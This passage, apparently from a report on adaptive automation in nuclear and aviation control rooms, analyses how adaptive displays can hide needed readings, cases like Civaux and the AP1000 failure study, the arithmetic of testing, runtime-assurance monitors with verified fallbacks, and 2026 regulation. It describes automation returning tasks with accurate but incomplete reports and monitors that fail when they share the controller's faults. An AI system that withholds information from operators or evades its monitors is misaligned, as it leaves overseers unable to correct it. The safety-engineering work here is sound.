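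A system that changes content can leave information out, summarise it or lower its quality, for example by sending video at fewer frames per second. Even an accurate summary can mislead. If one boiler tube is at 400 °C and another at 500 °C, their average of 450 °C may look normal even though the second tube is too hot.

### How information disappears

A display can hide what the operator needs through a series of steps that each look reasonable:

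1. The operator opens the feedwater page, and the system infers that the crew is working on the pumps.
2. It removes the burner readings, which that task does not normally require.
3. The operator turns the burners down to gain time, but a fuel valve sticks and the heat hardly falls.
4. The water level keeps dropping quickly. With no burner reading in view, the operator blames the pumps and stays on the feedwater page.
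5. The system treats this continued work on the pumps as evidence that its inference was right, and keeps the burner readings hidden.

A mistake about the operator's task is hard to correct because the system infers the task from actions that its own display has influenced. An intent estimator should therefore give little weight to actions that its display made likely, such as a zoom on the pumps once the feedwater page is open.

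The control room at Three Mile Island had no adaptive display, but the 1979 accident there shows how much one missing reading can matter. A relief valve stuck open after the control system had ordered it to close, according to *Prise en compte des facteurs organisationnels et humains lors de la conception*, a textbook chapter from IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute. The display was based on the order, not the valve's position. Partly because of this, the operators stopped the emergency injection of water, and the reactor core melted.

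Missing information is harder to notice than a wrong action. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system is hiding an active warning, and that a system that hides nothing shows a warning on 2% of shifts. A screen without warnings is then almost equally likely in both cases, so seeing no warnings raises the probability of a hidden one only from 1% to 1.02%. Now suppose a different fault, also with a 1% chance of being present, makes the system start pump B by mistake on half of shifts, while a system without the fault does so on one shift in a thousand. If pump B starts unexpectedly, the probability of that fault rises from 1% to about 83%.

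A missing reading is harder to notice than a wrong action, which happens at a particular moment and often involves movement or noise. The operator has to remember that the reading should be there, and it could be missing for many harmless reasons. IRSN reports that in 2010, poor screens and operating documents at the Civaux nuclear plant helped explain why nobody noticed for a month that the fire protection for some transformers was in the wrong configuration. At Fessenheim a year earlier, the crew was late to detect a reading that had crossed its limit, partly because a display could show only five readings while the operating document required the crew to monitor 14 sensors.

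### Moved controls and returned tasks

In a conventional control room, each instrument has a fixed place and is always visible, so operators learn where to look. An adaptive display can make this habit unreliable. Suppose the control for turning down the burners is at the lower right of the start-up page, and the control for starting pump B is in the same place on the pump page. If the page changes while an operator is reaching to turn down the burners, they may start the pump instead.

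Warning people about the change may not be enough to prevent mistakes. In 2004, a field worker at the Belleville-sur-Loire plant in France opened a valve while trying to close it, and the water level in the fuel storage pool fell. The valve's handwheel was mounted underneath, so it turned the opposite way from usual. IRSN notes that even workers who know about such valves can revert to the usual direction when they are stressed, hurried or interrupted.

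The system can also return a task to the operator without reporting what it has already tried. Suppose it has tried to start pump B twice, and the motor must now cool before a third attempt. It returns the task with the accurate but incomplete message "pump B stopped". The operator, unaware of the two attempts, presses start and damages the motor.

Operators in Nordic nuclear plants have described similar difficulties with the automatic procedure that starts up and shuts down the turbine. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) summarises research by Hurlen and others with 19 participants from five control rooms. A typical installation had about six sequences, with 15 to 20 main steps and 50 to 70 smaller ones in all. If a sequence stopped partway, operators found it hard to work out what remained to be done. They also reported unexpected behaviour when they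 switched from manual to automatic operation, and difficulty coordinating the turbine sequence with their other procedures. The operators' accounts show that these problems are real, but not how often they occur.

Even when the system adapts correctly, operators have to keep track of its changes. If it makes ten changes in the eight minutes after a trip, and the operator needs six seconds to understand each one, keeping track takes a minute. Designers should subtract that minute from any time the changes save.

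*Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes what happens when operators lose track of what an automated system is doing. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. It is most likely when the system can act by itself, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and the displays give little sign of what it is doing. Pilots often discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their instruments, and by then they may have to correct the flight path as well as the automation.

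A mode error occurs when someone takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report published by CSERIAC, a US defence centre for ergonomics, attributes such errors to flaws in the design of computerised devices as well as to the people using them. Adaptive systems can have many modes. A system that can switch six features on or off independently has 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, possible configurations, and operators are unlikely to practise in most of them.

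### From paper to adaptive procedures

Nuclear power provides some of the most useful evidence on these problems, because its operators follow written procedures for most tasks. In most plants, each operator still has a paper copy. Operators read steps aloud and write notes and times in the margins, while the supervisor follows along in another copy. Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring (2011) described computerised procedures as an emerging alternative to paper in *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*. Fernandes and colleagues (2024) still found few examples of computerised procedures in the literature.

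IEEE 1786, a standard from an international engineering association, defines three types of computerised procedure system.

| Type | What it can do | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows the procedure's text on a screen | Displays step 74, with a link to the page on pump trips |
| 2 | Adds live plant data and evaluates the procedure's conditions, but cannot issue commands | Marks "pump A running" as no longer true |
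| 3 | Adds controls and may carry out sequences of steps automatically | Turns down the burners and starts pump B |

The standard restricts automatic sequences in type 3 to steps that need little oversight. Operators must also have the procedures and training to do these steps by hand. Fernandes and colleagues place adaptive procedures in type 3, but a type 2 system can cause many of the same problems. It can wrongly mark a condition as met, and the operator may then take the wrong action.

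Computerised procedures have advantages. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2020 simulator experiment in which crews performed better on several tasks with a type 1 system than with paper. In another trial, workers used a prototype that showed only the steps relevant to current conditions. They departed from the best path through the procedure less often than with paper, but took longer. Workers entered the conditions themselves, so the prototype could not hide a needed step by inferring their task incorrectly.

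In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025), Schreck, Matthews and colleagues tested two levels of automation in a simulated emergency procedure. The level of automation affected several measures of workload by 0.4 to 0.6 times the typical spread between people, a medium-sized effect. Workload tended to be lower than in an earlier study of conventional operation, although comparisons between separate studies are less reliable. Lower workload does not show that the procedure was safer, since an operator who cannot see a problem also has less to do. Schreck and colleagues warn that automation may reduce situation awareness and lead people to trust it too much or too little.

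### Nine hours in the wrong procedure

France's four N4 reactors, at Chooz and Civaux, joined the grid between 1996 and 1999. They were the first nuclear plants to computerise all of their control, including accident procedures, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Feedback from computerized plants*. Their system selects an emergency procedure based on the state of the plant and presents it as an interactive flowchart. This is adaptive in the sense used by Feigh and colleagues, although engineers scripted the response. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems in nuclear plants changed only on an operator's command, but they define adaptive automation as a change in how much the automation does. The N4 system is compatible with their finding because it changes the operator's instructions.

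At each step, the computer checks the operator's decision against its own data. Because operators might have information missing from that data, the designers allowed them to override, or "force", a step.

On 12 May 1998, a pipe 25 centimetres across cracked in the cooling system of Civaux's first reactor while the reactor was shut down during its start-up tests. Global Chance, a group of experts critical of nuclear power, puts the leak at 30 cubic metres an hour and reports that the event was rated level 2 on the international scale, which runs up to 7. Steam from the leak set off the fire alarms. IRSN reports that the alarms complicated the start of the response and led to a poorly suited strategy. The designers had not planned for a leak and a fire alarm at the same time.

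The crew then spent more than nine hours looping through the leak procedure without finding or isolating the leak. A procedure that chooses actions from the plant's state can easily loop like this, because if the actions do not stop the leak, the state stays much the same and the procedure leads back to the same actions. The crew resolved the event only with help from the national crisis organisation and by taking actions outside the procedures. Investigators later found that operators had forced a very large number of steps.

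Those overrides were an important warning, because dozens of forced steps suggest that the procedure does not fit the situation, while a single one may mean that the operator has made a mistake or has better information. A system could count the overrides and advise the crew to reconsider the whole strategy. It could also detect that the crew had passed the same step three times with no change in the leak. Neither check would require the system to identify the leak.

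The same control room had problems in normal operation. Its designers wanted to give operators information when they needed it, rather than display everything all the time. Operators could call up about 800 control screens, more than 4,000 alarm sheets and thousands of procedure screens. Evaluations in 1998 and 1999 found that operators struggled to form an overall picture of the plant. A routine test that took ten minutes in the previous generation of plants took three hours and involved 54 screens.

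Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the plants, concluded that the cause was too little study of how operators actually worked, rather than computerisation itself. This explanation is plausible for the routine test, which observation in an existing plant would have revealed, but less convincing for Civaux, because nobody could have watched operators handle a combination of events that the designers had not foreseen.

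EDF ran more simulator trials for its next design, the EPR at Flamanville. It had planned for one operator to run both the reactor and the steam side of the plant with automated guidance, but the trials led it to return to two. Good guidance can evidently leave operators with more work than its designers expect.

### When the procedure system is wrong

The AP1000, a newer reactor design, has a procedure system that displays live data and checks whether the conditions for each step are met. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 pilot study at a training simulator. The researchers made the system fail in three ways: it evaluated steps wrongly, lost the operators' place in the procedure, or shut down completely and left the operators with paper procedures.

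Fernandes and colleagues report that the operators always checked the steps themselves, whatever the system indicated, but still sometimes missed its errors. When the system lost track of their place or shut down, some struggled to remember which step they had reached.

The missed errors are worrying because these operators were still checking. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that such errors are especially hard to catch when the system's wrong answer matches what the operator already expects. Suppose the pump crew's procedure has a green tick beside "pump B isolation valve open". An operator who sees the tick before looking at the valve display is looking for confirmation, and may read an ambiguous symbol as "open". Having to enter the valve's position before seeing the system's answer would make the operator read the symbol more carefully.

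Losing one's place is a different problem, because the operators had relied on the system to track their progress, which they would do themselves on paper. Marking each step by hand creates a record that survives a computer failure, and may also help the person remember the step. In the 2026 tests of NuHF-Claw, students ticked every step on a paper card, and none missed a step. This safeguard takes little effort, although a crew in an emergency may not keep it up.

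Taylor and colleagues intended their study to explore how operators respond and to identify questions for later research. It shows that trained people can miss these errors, but it does not show how often crews in a working plant would miss them.

### Halden's adaptive prototype

Researchers at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, tested a procedure system that is closer to an intelligent agent. In *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Bisio and Bloch (2023) had operators use a prototype during a normal operating procedure on a simulator. The prototype carried out most steps automatically and could adapt to minor deviations. When it detected a disturbance that affected the procedure, it stopped and showed the operator information about the event.

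The operators liked the automation for long, routine sequences but tended to take back control in more critical ones. This conflicts with a common plan for adaptive systems to take over more work as the situation becomes more demanding. The operators also liked having the system stop when something interfered, partly because the procedure gave them context for diagnosing the problem.

In the first set of sessions, each operator had a paper copy of the procedure. Most began by comparing the system's actions with the paper, then stopped once they saw that the screen showed the most important information and the system behaved as expected. Before the second set, operators learned about the system as a group, and nobody used the paper procedure. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that trust developed more quickly because the operators had experienced the adaptive features earlier.

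This trust may have been reasonable, since the prototype was working properly. But operators can't rule out rare errors from a few successful runs. If a system makes a mistake in one procedure out of 50, an operator has about a 90% chance of seeing five correct runs in a row. The Halden operators gave up an independent check based on this kind of evidence. The AP1000 study would be a good model for the next trial, in which the prototype should sometimes be wrong without stopping.

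Bisio and Bloch call their results encouraging and report high acceptance and generally positive feedback. Their study was exploratory and used a normal procedure, so it supports further development more than use in emergencies.

### Relying on the procedure and departing from it

The nuclear cases appear to support opposite conclusions about operators. Observers saw signs of over-reliance in the N4 crews, who accepted the system's recommendations when in doubt. But Fernandes and colleagues also describe a Halden study of complex emergencies (Massaiu and Holmgren, 2017) in which 67% of the crews' adaptations had positive consequences. An adaptation was a deliberate decision or action that the current step did not call for.

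These were different crews in different studies, so the figure does not show that the N4 operators would have done better by trusting themselves, or that departing from procedures is generally safe. The crews chose when to depart from procedures, presumably when they thought the procedure fitted badly, and the emergencies required adaptation. Researchers also judged the consequences qualitatively.

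The size of the harms and benefits also matters. If all of the remaining 33% of adaptations did harm, adapting would be beneficial on average only if the average harm was less than about twice the average benefit. Some of that 33% may have had no effect, which would make the balance more favourable. But if a good adaptation saves ten minutes and a bad one damages the reactor, a success rate of 67% is far too low. Plants therefore have good reason to keep strict procedures for irreversible actions, even if their operators usually improvise well.

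Both observations can be true because operators rely on the system at some moments and on their own judgement at others. An operator who has a clear idea of what is wrong can depart from the procedure for a reason. One who is unsure is more likely to accept the system's recommendation, but an unusual event may have made that recommendation wrong too. At Civaux, the steam caused misleading alarms and also misled the people responding to them.

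An adaptive procedure should help operators understand the purpose of each step. Massaiu and Holmgren's study included a tool that showed the procedure's general purpose and the crew's progress towards it, along with an experienced technical adviser for some crews. For example, if the procedure explains that starting pump B is meant to restore feedwater before the level reaches its limit, the crew still knows what it has to achieve when pump B cannot run.

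Fernandes and colleagues argue on similar grounds that procedures are tools for operators, not complete instructions for running a plant. They expect adaptive automation, along with operator training and more capable systems, to offer the best chance of keeping performance, reliability and safety high in the control room. But they describe the benefits of adaptive automation for operators as a working hypothesis and acknowledge that its safety problems are hard to anticipate. The evidence supports that caution, because it shows that crews need room to use their expertise but does not yet show that adaptive procedures give them more room than well-designed fixed ones.

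### Remedies and their evidence

Miller and Dorneich recommend designing displays for times when the system is wrong. An off switch helps, but it is crude because the operator loses all the system's help to undo one mistake. They suggest letting users authorise changes, announcing changes before and after they happen, and providing a quick way back to the previous display. These suggestions come from experience with associate systems, not from experiments comparing the remedies.

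Announcing changes can prevent surprises, but every announcement is another interruption. Announcements also need to describe the consequence of the change, so "burner readings hidden" is more useful to the operator than "display changed". The four-button panel in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate kept the system's current assessment in view, so pilots could check it when they had time. The trials did not measure the panel's effect separately.

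A display could show operators what it has hidden by leaving a labelled gap where each reading had been, or by listing the missing items along one edge. Miller and Dorneich also mention showing a small picture of the previous screen inside the new one. None of the nuclear studies above tested these ideas separately. To test the labelled gap fairly, researchers could hide a reading that crews need, give only some crews the gap, and measure how long each crew takes to find the reading.

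A **quick-return** button lets operators restore the previous view without searching through menus. The system must then leave that view in place for a while, or it may repeat the change based on the same evidence. Operators also need to understand that the button restores only the display. If the system has started pump B, returning to the old page will not stop the pump. The helicopter had a similar feature, buttons for correcting the task the system had inferred, but the trials did not measure how much they improved safety.

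There is somewhat better evidence for fixed displays, from the N4 simulator trials. The safety engineer independently checks the crew's response to an accident, and the designers had planned for the engineer to share a workstation with the supervisor. In the first full trials, the engineer looked at the same screens as the supervisor and became involved in the supervisor's work. After further trials, EDF stationed the engineer at a separate panel of conventional instruments. This suggests that a person checking a crew should not depend on the display that guides the crew. The same would apply to an adaptive display, because a second person viewing the same filtered screen cannot notice what it leaves out.

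A fixed overview is not enough on its own. The N4 control room had a large wall display of the main readings, visible from every workstation, but operators struggled to form an overall picture. Designers have to keep visible what the crew would need if the system had misjudged the situation. For the pump crew, that includes the water level, burner heat, both pumps' flows and the state of their valves. The controls for these should also stay in one place.

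Designing these features deserves more money than it has usually received. Miller and Dorneich estimate that user interfaces typically took 5% or less of the effort in associate programmes, even though operators experience every system fault through the interface.

The simulated lunar landings described earlier support **training on failures**, because people detected failures better when failures were more frequent. The AP1000 study shows which failures a nuclear simulator could include, but it did not test whether practising with them improves detection. Trainers would need to include small errors as well as complete breakdowns, because a crew that has practised only with obvious failures such as blank screens has not practised noticing one wrong tick in a procedure that otherwise looks normal.

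## How an adaptive system can be shown to be safe

Training can prepare a crew for a system that is sometimes wrong, but before the system goes into a control room, someone has to show how often it will be wrong and how much harm its errors could do. For scripted automation, engineers can list the conditions and test the response to each. The standby start on pump B depends on whether the feature is on and whether pump A is running, so engineers have only four cases to test.

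### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose an adaptive system manages 12 tasks and can give each to the operator, to itself, or to both together. There are then 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, configurations. If simulating a pump trip takes ten minutes, running the simulation once in every configuration would take about ten years without a break.

The order of changes matters too, because an operator who has just handed over control of the water level knows more about it than one who never had control. Each change moves one of the 12 tasks to one of two other allocations, so there are 24 possible changes at each step. From each starting configuration, there are 24<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 million, possible sequences of five changes.

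Testers can be selective, since many software faults depend on only one or two settings. Fewer than 20 well-chosen configurations can cover every combination of allocations for any two of the 12 tasks. But the worst case for the pump crew combines a start-up, a stopped pump and a closed isolation valve. Tests that cover only pairs of conditions could easily miss it.

Another approach is to run a large random sample of trials and count the errors. If an adaptation is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 adaptation in 10,000 is wrong, testers need enough trials that a system with exactly that error rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

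0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

All 30,000 trials must be free of errors. If testers find one error, they need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. With a real crew and eight minutes per trial, 30,000 trials take 4,000 hours. The standard is still not very strict. A system that makes ten changes in each eight-hour shift makes almost 11,000 a year, so at this error rate it would be wrong about once a year in every control room.

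The trials must also represent the conditions in which people will use the system. If a pump trips on one shift in 1,000, a random sample of 30,000 shifts contains about 30 trips. Finding no errors in those 30 would show only that the error rate after a trip is below about 10%. Engineers can simulate more trips, but they will probably choose ones they have already thought of. If the system learns or its supplier updates it, the earlier trials tested a different system, and strictly speaking the trials have to start again.

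*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified in a 2024 assessment of gaps in its regulation of AI. Operating conditions can drift away from those in the training data, some inputs are very rare, and people may be unable to see how a model reached its output. There may also be no independent source of right answers (a "test oracle"). The lack of one is a particular problem for adaptive displays, because experts may disagree about whether the system should have hidden the burner readings at a given moment.

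### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also accept that they will never test the complex system fully, and limit the damage it can do. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha set out a way to do this, known as the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

- A complex controller does the work in normal conditions. Nobody has verified it fully.
- A simpler fallback controller can keep the process safe, and engineers have verified that it does.
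- A monitor tracks the state of the process.
- A switching rule hands control to the fallback when the process gets too close to the edge of its safe range.

This is the basis of runtime assurance. Engineers have to verify the fallback, the monitor and the rule, all of which can be small. The complex controller can then be a planner or a neural network that nobody fully understands.

The design is safe only if the switch happens while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a planning agent is managing the power plant's recovery after pump A trips. Just after the trip, the boiler has eight minutes of water, meaning the water would last eight minutes at full heat before reaching the limit. The fallback turns the burners down to half heat and starts pump B. The burners take one minute to respond, which uses one minute of water. Pump B needs another two minutes to deliver enough water, and at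 half heat this uses one more minute of water. The fallback therefore needs at least two minutes of water.

Switching at exactly two would be too late. If the monitor checks every 30 seconds, the water could fall past two just after a check. The level sensor might also read half a minute too high. The monitor should therefore switch when

*m* ≤ *F* + *rT* + *e*,

where *m* is the measured water, *F* is what the fallback uses, *r* is the fastest rate at which the water can fall, *T* is the time between checks, and *e* is the largest sensor error. Here the threshold is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 minutes of water, so the planner has five minutes to solve the problem before the fallback takes over. A more cautious threshold of six would leave it only two minutes, and would often interrupt a plan that was about to succeed.

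The guarantee depends on these numbers being accurate. A leaking pipe would increase both *F* and *r*. If a technician has closed pump B's isolation valve, the fallback cannot deliver water however early it starts. A fallback should therefore depend on as little as possible. Shutting off the burners is far more dependable than starting pump B, although the crew would lose most of a shift's work. A designer could use both, and shut off the burners if pump B fails to deliver water. Aircraft are harder to protect because they cannot stop in mid-air, so their fallback must be able to fly them.

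Aerospace researchers have adopted the method. Grosvenor and colleagues cite 2020 work on flight control by Schierman and others, and a 2024 study in which Dunlap and others applied the method to a spacecraft controller trained by trial and error. The ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft works on much the same principle, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

GURU, which Grosvenor and colleagues developed at the company MSBAI, extends the pattern to a hierarchy of software agents. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physics model makes the final decision. In one case, the physics solver caught a wrong prediction that a learned model had made with high confidence. The team's strongest results come from aerodynamic simulations and space operations, and parts of its design for reactor control are still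 research goals. These results support the general pattern but do not show that it makes a control room safer.

A monitor is much less useful if it has the same faults as the system it checks. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, a 2026 NRC report on digital control systems found that the main concern about simultaneous failures was software faults present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, so a second copy of the planner would make a poor monitor. The planner's own confidence is not enough either, because models' uncertainty estimates tend to be less accurate in unfamiliar conditions. The approval gate in NuHF-Claw has a similar weakness, since a language model supplies part of its evidence.

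### Harm that passes through the operator

Runtime assurance suits a system that acts on the plant, because the monitor can inspect each command before it reaches a pump or valve. When a system hides an alarm or reorders a checklist, it sends no such command. If it postpones the oil check on pump B and the operator then starts the pump, the monitor can inspect only the start command, which the operator is authorized to give.

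Engineers could monitor the operator's commands as well. An interlock that blocks pump B from starting against a closed valve would prevent some mistakes. But interlocks also restrict the person the plant relies on when something unforeseen happens. At Civaux, for example, the crew resolved the leak partly by taking actions outside the procedures. Interlocks also don't help when the mistake is a failure to act, such as not shutting a stuck fuel valve because nobody has noticed it.

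A monitor for the display would have to inspect what the operator sees. It could use the same four parts as Simplex, with a fixed, well-tested display as the fallback. Defining an unsafe display is the difficult part. Designers would need at least a list of information that the system must never hide, cover or make too small to read.

The recovery condition can help decide what goes on this list. Suppose the system has hidden the burner readings and the monitor restores them. Recovery then depends on the crew noticing that the heat is too high, understanding why and acting. If this typically takes three minutes, and crews vary as much as NuHF-Claw assumes, restoring the readings four minutes before the limit would be too late about 15% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the monitor must restore them almost six minutes before the limit, and to reduce it to 1 in 10,000, about 8.5 minutes before,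 which is more time than the crew has after the trip. The burner readings therefore belong on the protected list, while the system could safely hide a reading that nobody will need for an hour.

Checklists need rules about order. Suppose a recovery has six steps: turn down the burners, call the technician, check the isolation valve, check the oil, start pump B, and return the feedwater valve to automatic control. There are 720 possible orders, but only 60 are acceptable if both checks must come before the pump starts and automatic control must come after. Software can test a proposed order against such rules almost instantly, no matter how the adaptive system chose it. Postponed steps also need a deadline. If the system postponed the oil check, it would have to bring it back before anyone could start pump B.

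The monitor should check the picture on the screen, since a fault in the graphics software could remove a reading that the adaptive system meant to show. It should also compare important indicators with the plant's sensors. Otherwise, a monitored display could still show a green tick beside a closed valve.

These rules would catch many harmful changes, but people have to write them in advance, so the list of protected information can omit something that matters only in an unforeseen situation. If designers protect everything to be safe, the system cannot rearrange anything, and the crew again sees a dozen alarms in order of arrival. The monitor also cannot detect whether an operator has understood a visible reading.

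### Proofs that include a person

Hajnorouzi and colleagues try to include human behaviour in the safety proof. Any strategy their solver finds is mathematically guaranteed to keep the car safe with a simplified model of the driver.

The guarantee covers every behaviour in the driver model, but real drivers may do things the model leaves out. The researchers built the model from a limited number of simulated drives and used random tests to check that it matched the simulation, so rare behaviour could be missing. They propose running the finished strategy against the full simulation and using any failures to improve the model. They had not yet done this in their driving example and cannot guarantee that repeating it will ever produce a satisfactory model. For a control room, the method could show that a design is unsafe even with a well-behaved operator, but not that it is safe with a real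 one.

### Estimating human error

The nuclear industry estimates how people will perform through human reliability analysis, which assesses how likely human errors are and how they would affect the whole plant. Analysts usually begin with a tree of possible events. For the pump trip, suppose the crew fails to notice the falling water level 1% of the time, fails to turn down the burners 2% of the time, and fails to start pump B 0.5% of the time. If all three tasks are necessary, the chance of failure is

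1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995) ≈ 3.5%.

These probabilities are invented. In practice, analysts start with typical error rates and adjust them for conditions such as stress, time pressure and display quality. Xiao and colleagues describe how the methods have developed. THERP, an early method, was designed for control rooms with dials and switches. It treats each step mainly as a success or a failure and models little of the operator's thinking. SPAR-H adjusts for conditions with fixed multipliers. The NRC's newer IDHEAS method traces errors to failures in detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do or acting. IDHEAS looks the most suitable for adaptive displays, which mainly affect detection and understanding, but one version of it takes considerable effort to apply.

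All of these methods are harder to apply to adaptive procedures. Fernandes and colleagues point out that each transfer of control between the operator and the system can create another version of the scenario. With three tasks and three ways to allocate each, the small tree above becomes 27 trees. They suggest that analysts may still be able to use traditional methods if the triggers stay within the modelled scenario. Analysts could first assume that people do everything, then add versions with transfers of control.

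A more serious difficulty is that people's performance depends on what they were doing beforehand. Fernandes and colleagues ask whether an operator who has carried out many of the steps will have the same situation awareness as one who has only watched, and how their workloads will differ. Until these questions are answered, analysts do not know which error rates to use.

The history can also link errors that look independent. Suppose an operator misses 1% of trips after working the plant by hand, but 10% after hours of watching, and the same is true of the supervisor who is there to catch the operator's mistakes. If the system has left both of them passive before 30% of trips, each misses 3.7% of trips on average. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.14% chance that both miss the same trip. The true figure is 0.31%, more than twice as high, because the same passive periods make both of them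 more likely to miss a trip.

The kinds of error change too. Traditional analysis concentrates on steps that operators leave out. Software that tracks the procedure should prevent many of these omissions, so Fernandes and colleagues expect this approach to become less relevant. Analysts would have to give more weight to errors in which operators follow a wrong instruction or lose their place when the software fails. The AP1000 study found examples of both.

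Simulation may help analysts cover more scenarios. Ulrich, Lew and Park describe HUNTER, software that estimates errors, actions and timing by having a simulated operator run a simulated nuclear plant. It is built around the plants' operating procedures (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2024, *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance*). An analyst could in principle run thousands of versions of a pump trip, with control transferred at different moments. Xiao and colleagues caution that HUNTER requires specialised modelling languages and is hard to extend to new emergency procedures. Designers would also have to build in any decline in the simulated operator's performance after hours of monitoring, and they would need data from real crews to know how large to make it. The 1996 engine-monitoring experiment measured such a decline, but in volunteers using a flight simulator.

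### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Regulators have written a lot about AI in aircraft and nuclear plants, but little of it is binding yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out its position in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities ("EASA (2026)" in the table below). Grosvenor and colleagues describe the status of the other documents.

| Document | Source | Status |
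|---|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | EASA | Law since August 2024, with obligations taking effect in stages |
| Aviation specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) | EASA | Proposed in November 2025 |
| AI concept paper, issue 2 | EASA | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| AI concept paper, issue 3 | EASA | Draft guidance, published in June 2026 |
| Roadmap for AI safety assurance | Grosvenor and colleagues | Plan by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 2024 |
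| Process standard for AI in aircraft | Grosvenor and colleagues | In development by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE |
| Gap assessment | Grosvenor and colleagues | NRC study from 2024, which sets no rules |
| Part 57, for microreactors | Grosvenor and colleagues | Proposed by the NRC in 2026 |

The AI Act is the only law in the table, and it affects aviation mainly by changing the EU's existing aviation regulation. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. The draft concept paper extends the agency's guidance to systems that operate with a remote human user or none, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

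Europe's definition of AI is broad. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes expert systems and methods of search and optimisation, so a planner could qualify even if it never learns. But the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, so a handwritten rule that hides minor warnings during take-off probably falls outside it. If badly written, such a rule could still hide the same alarm as a badly designed agent.

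EASA also sorts systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems help people gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems need little or no human intervention. The level is a poor guide to the danger, because an aid that only rearranges the pump crew's screens might count as level 1, yet hiding the wrong reading could do as much harm as a wrong command. EASA partly deals with this by asking for evidence in proportion to both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

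The agency also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" A supplier who relied on the pump crew to veto a mistaken start within ten seconds would find it hard to show that this role is realistic.

Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US NRC expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, according to its gap assessment, and anticipates autonomous microreactors in its proposed Part 57. They argue that the nuclear, aviation and space documents all point to the same five requirements: a validated reference that makes the decision, an independent check on every important action, a way to handle unfamiliar inputs, a person who can override the system, and records covering the system's whole life.

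These are sensible requirements, but in the summary of their paper they overstate the case by writing that official guidance "now requires" this pattern. As they explain in the paper itself, the documents include proposals, roadmaps, research and an unfinished standard, and do not form a single certification regime. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it designed GURU around the same pattern. The list also has a gap for adaptive displays. A person needs accurate information about what is happening to override a system, and none of the five requirements specifically protects that information.

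On 21 September 2026, the FAA began limited use of an AI system called SMART to help manage air traffic around Washington (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend changes to routes and schedules. FAA staff must review its recommendations. According to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, it works as a planning layer alongside existing systems, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

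SMART is a much easier case than an aid that adapts during an emergency. It can identify problems hours or days ahead, which gives staff time to check its advice, and it does not take over the controllers' task of separating aircraft. Its launch therefore sets little precedent for a system that changes an operator's display in the minutes after a failure. It could still provide useful evidence from real working conditions if the FAA records which recommendations staff accept, change or reject, and what happens afterwards. At 100 recommendations a day, SMART would reach 30,000 in ten months.
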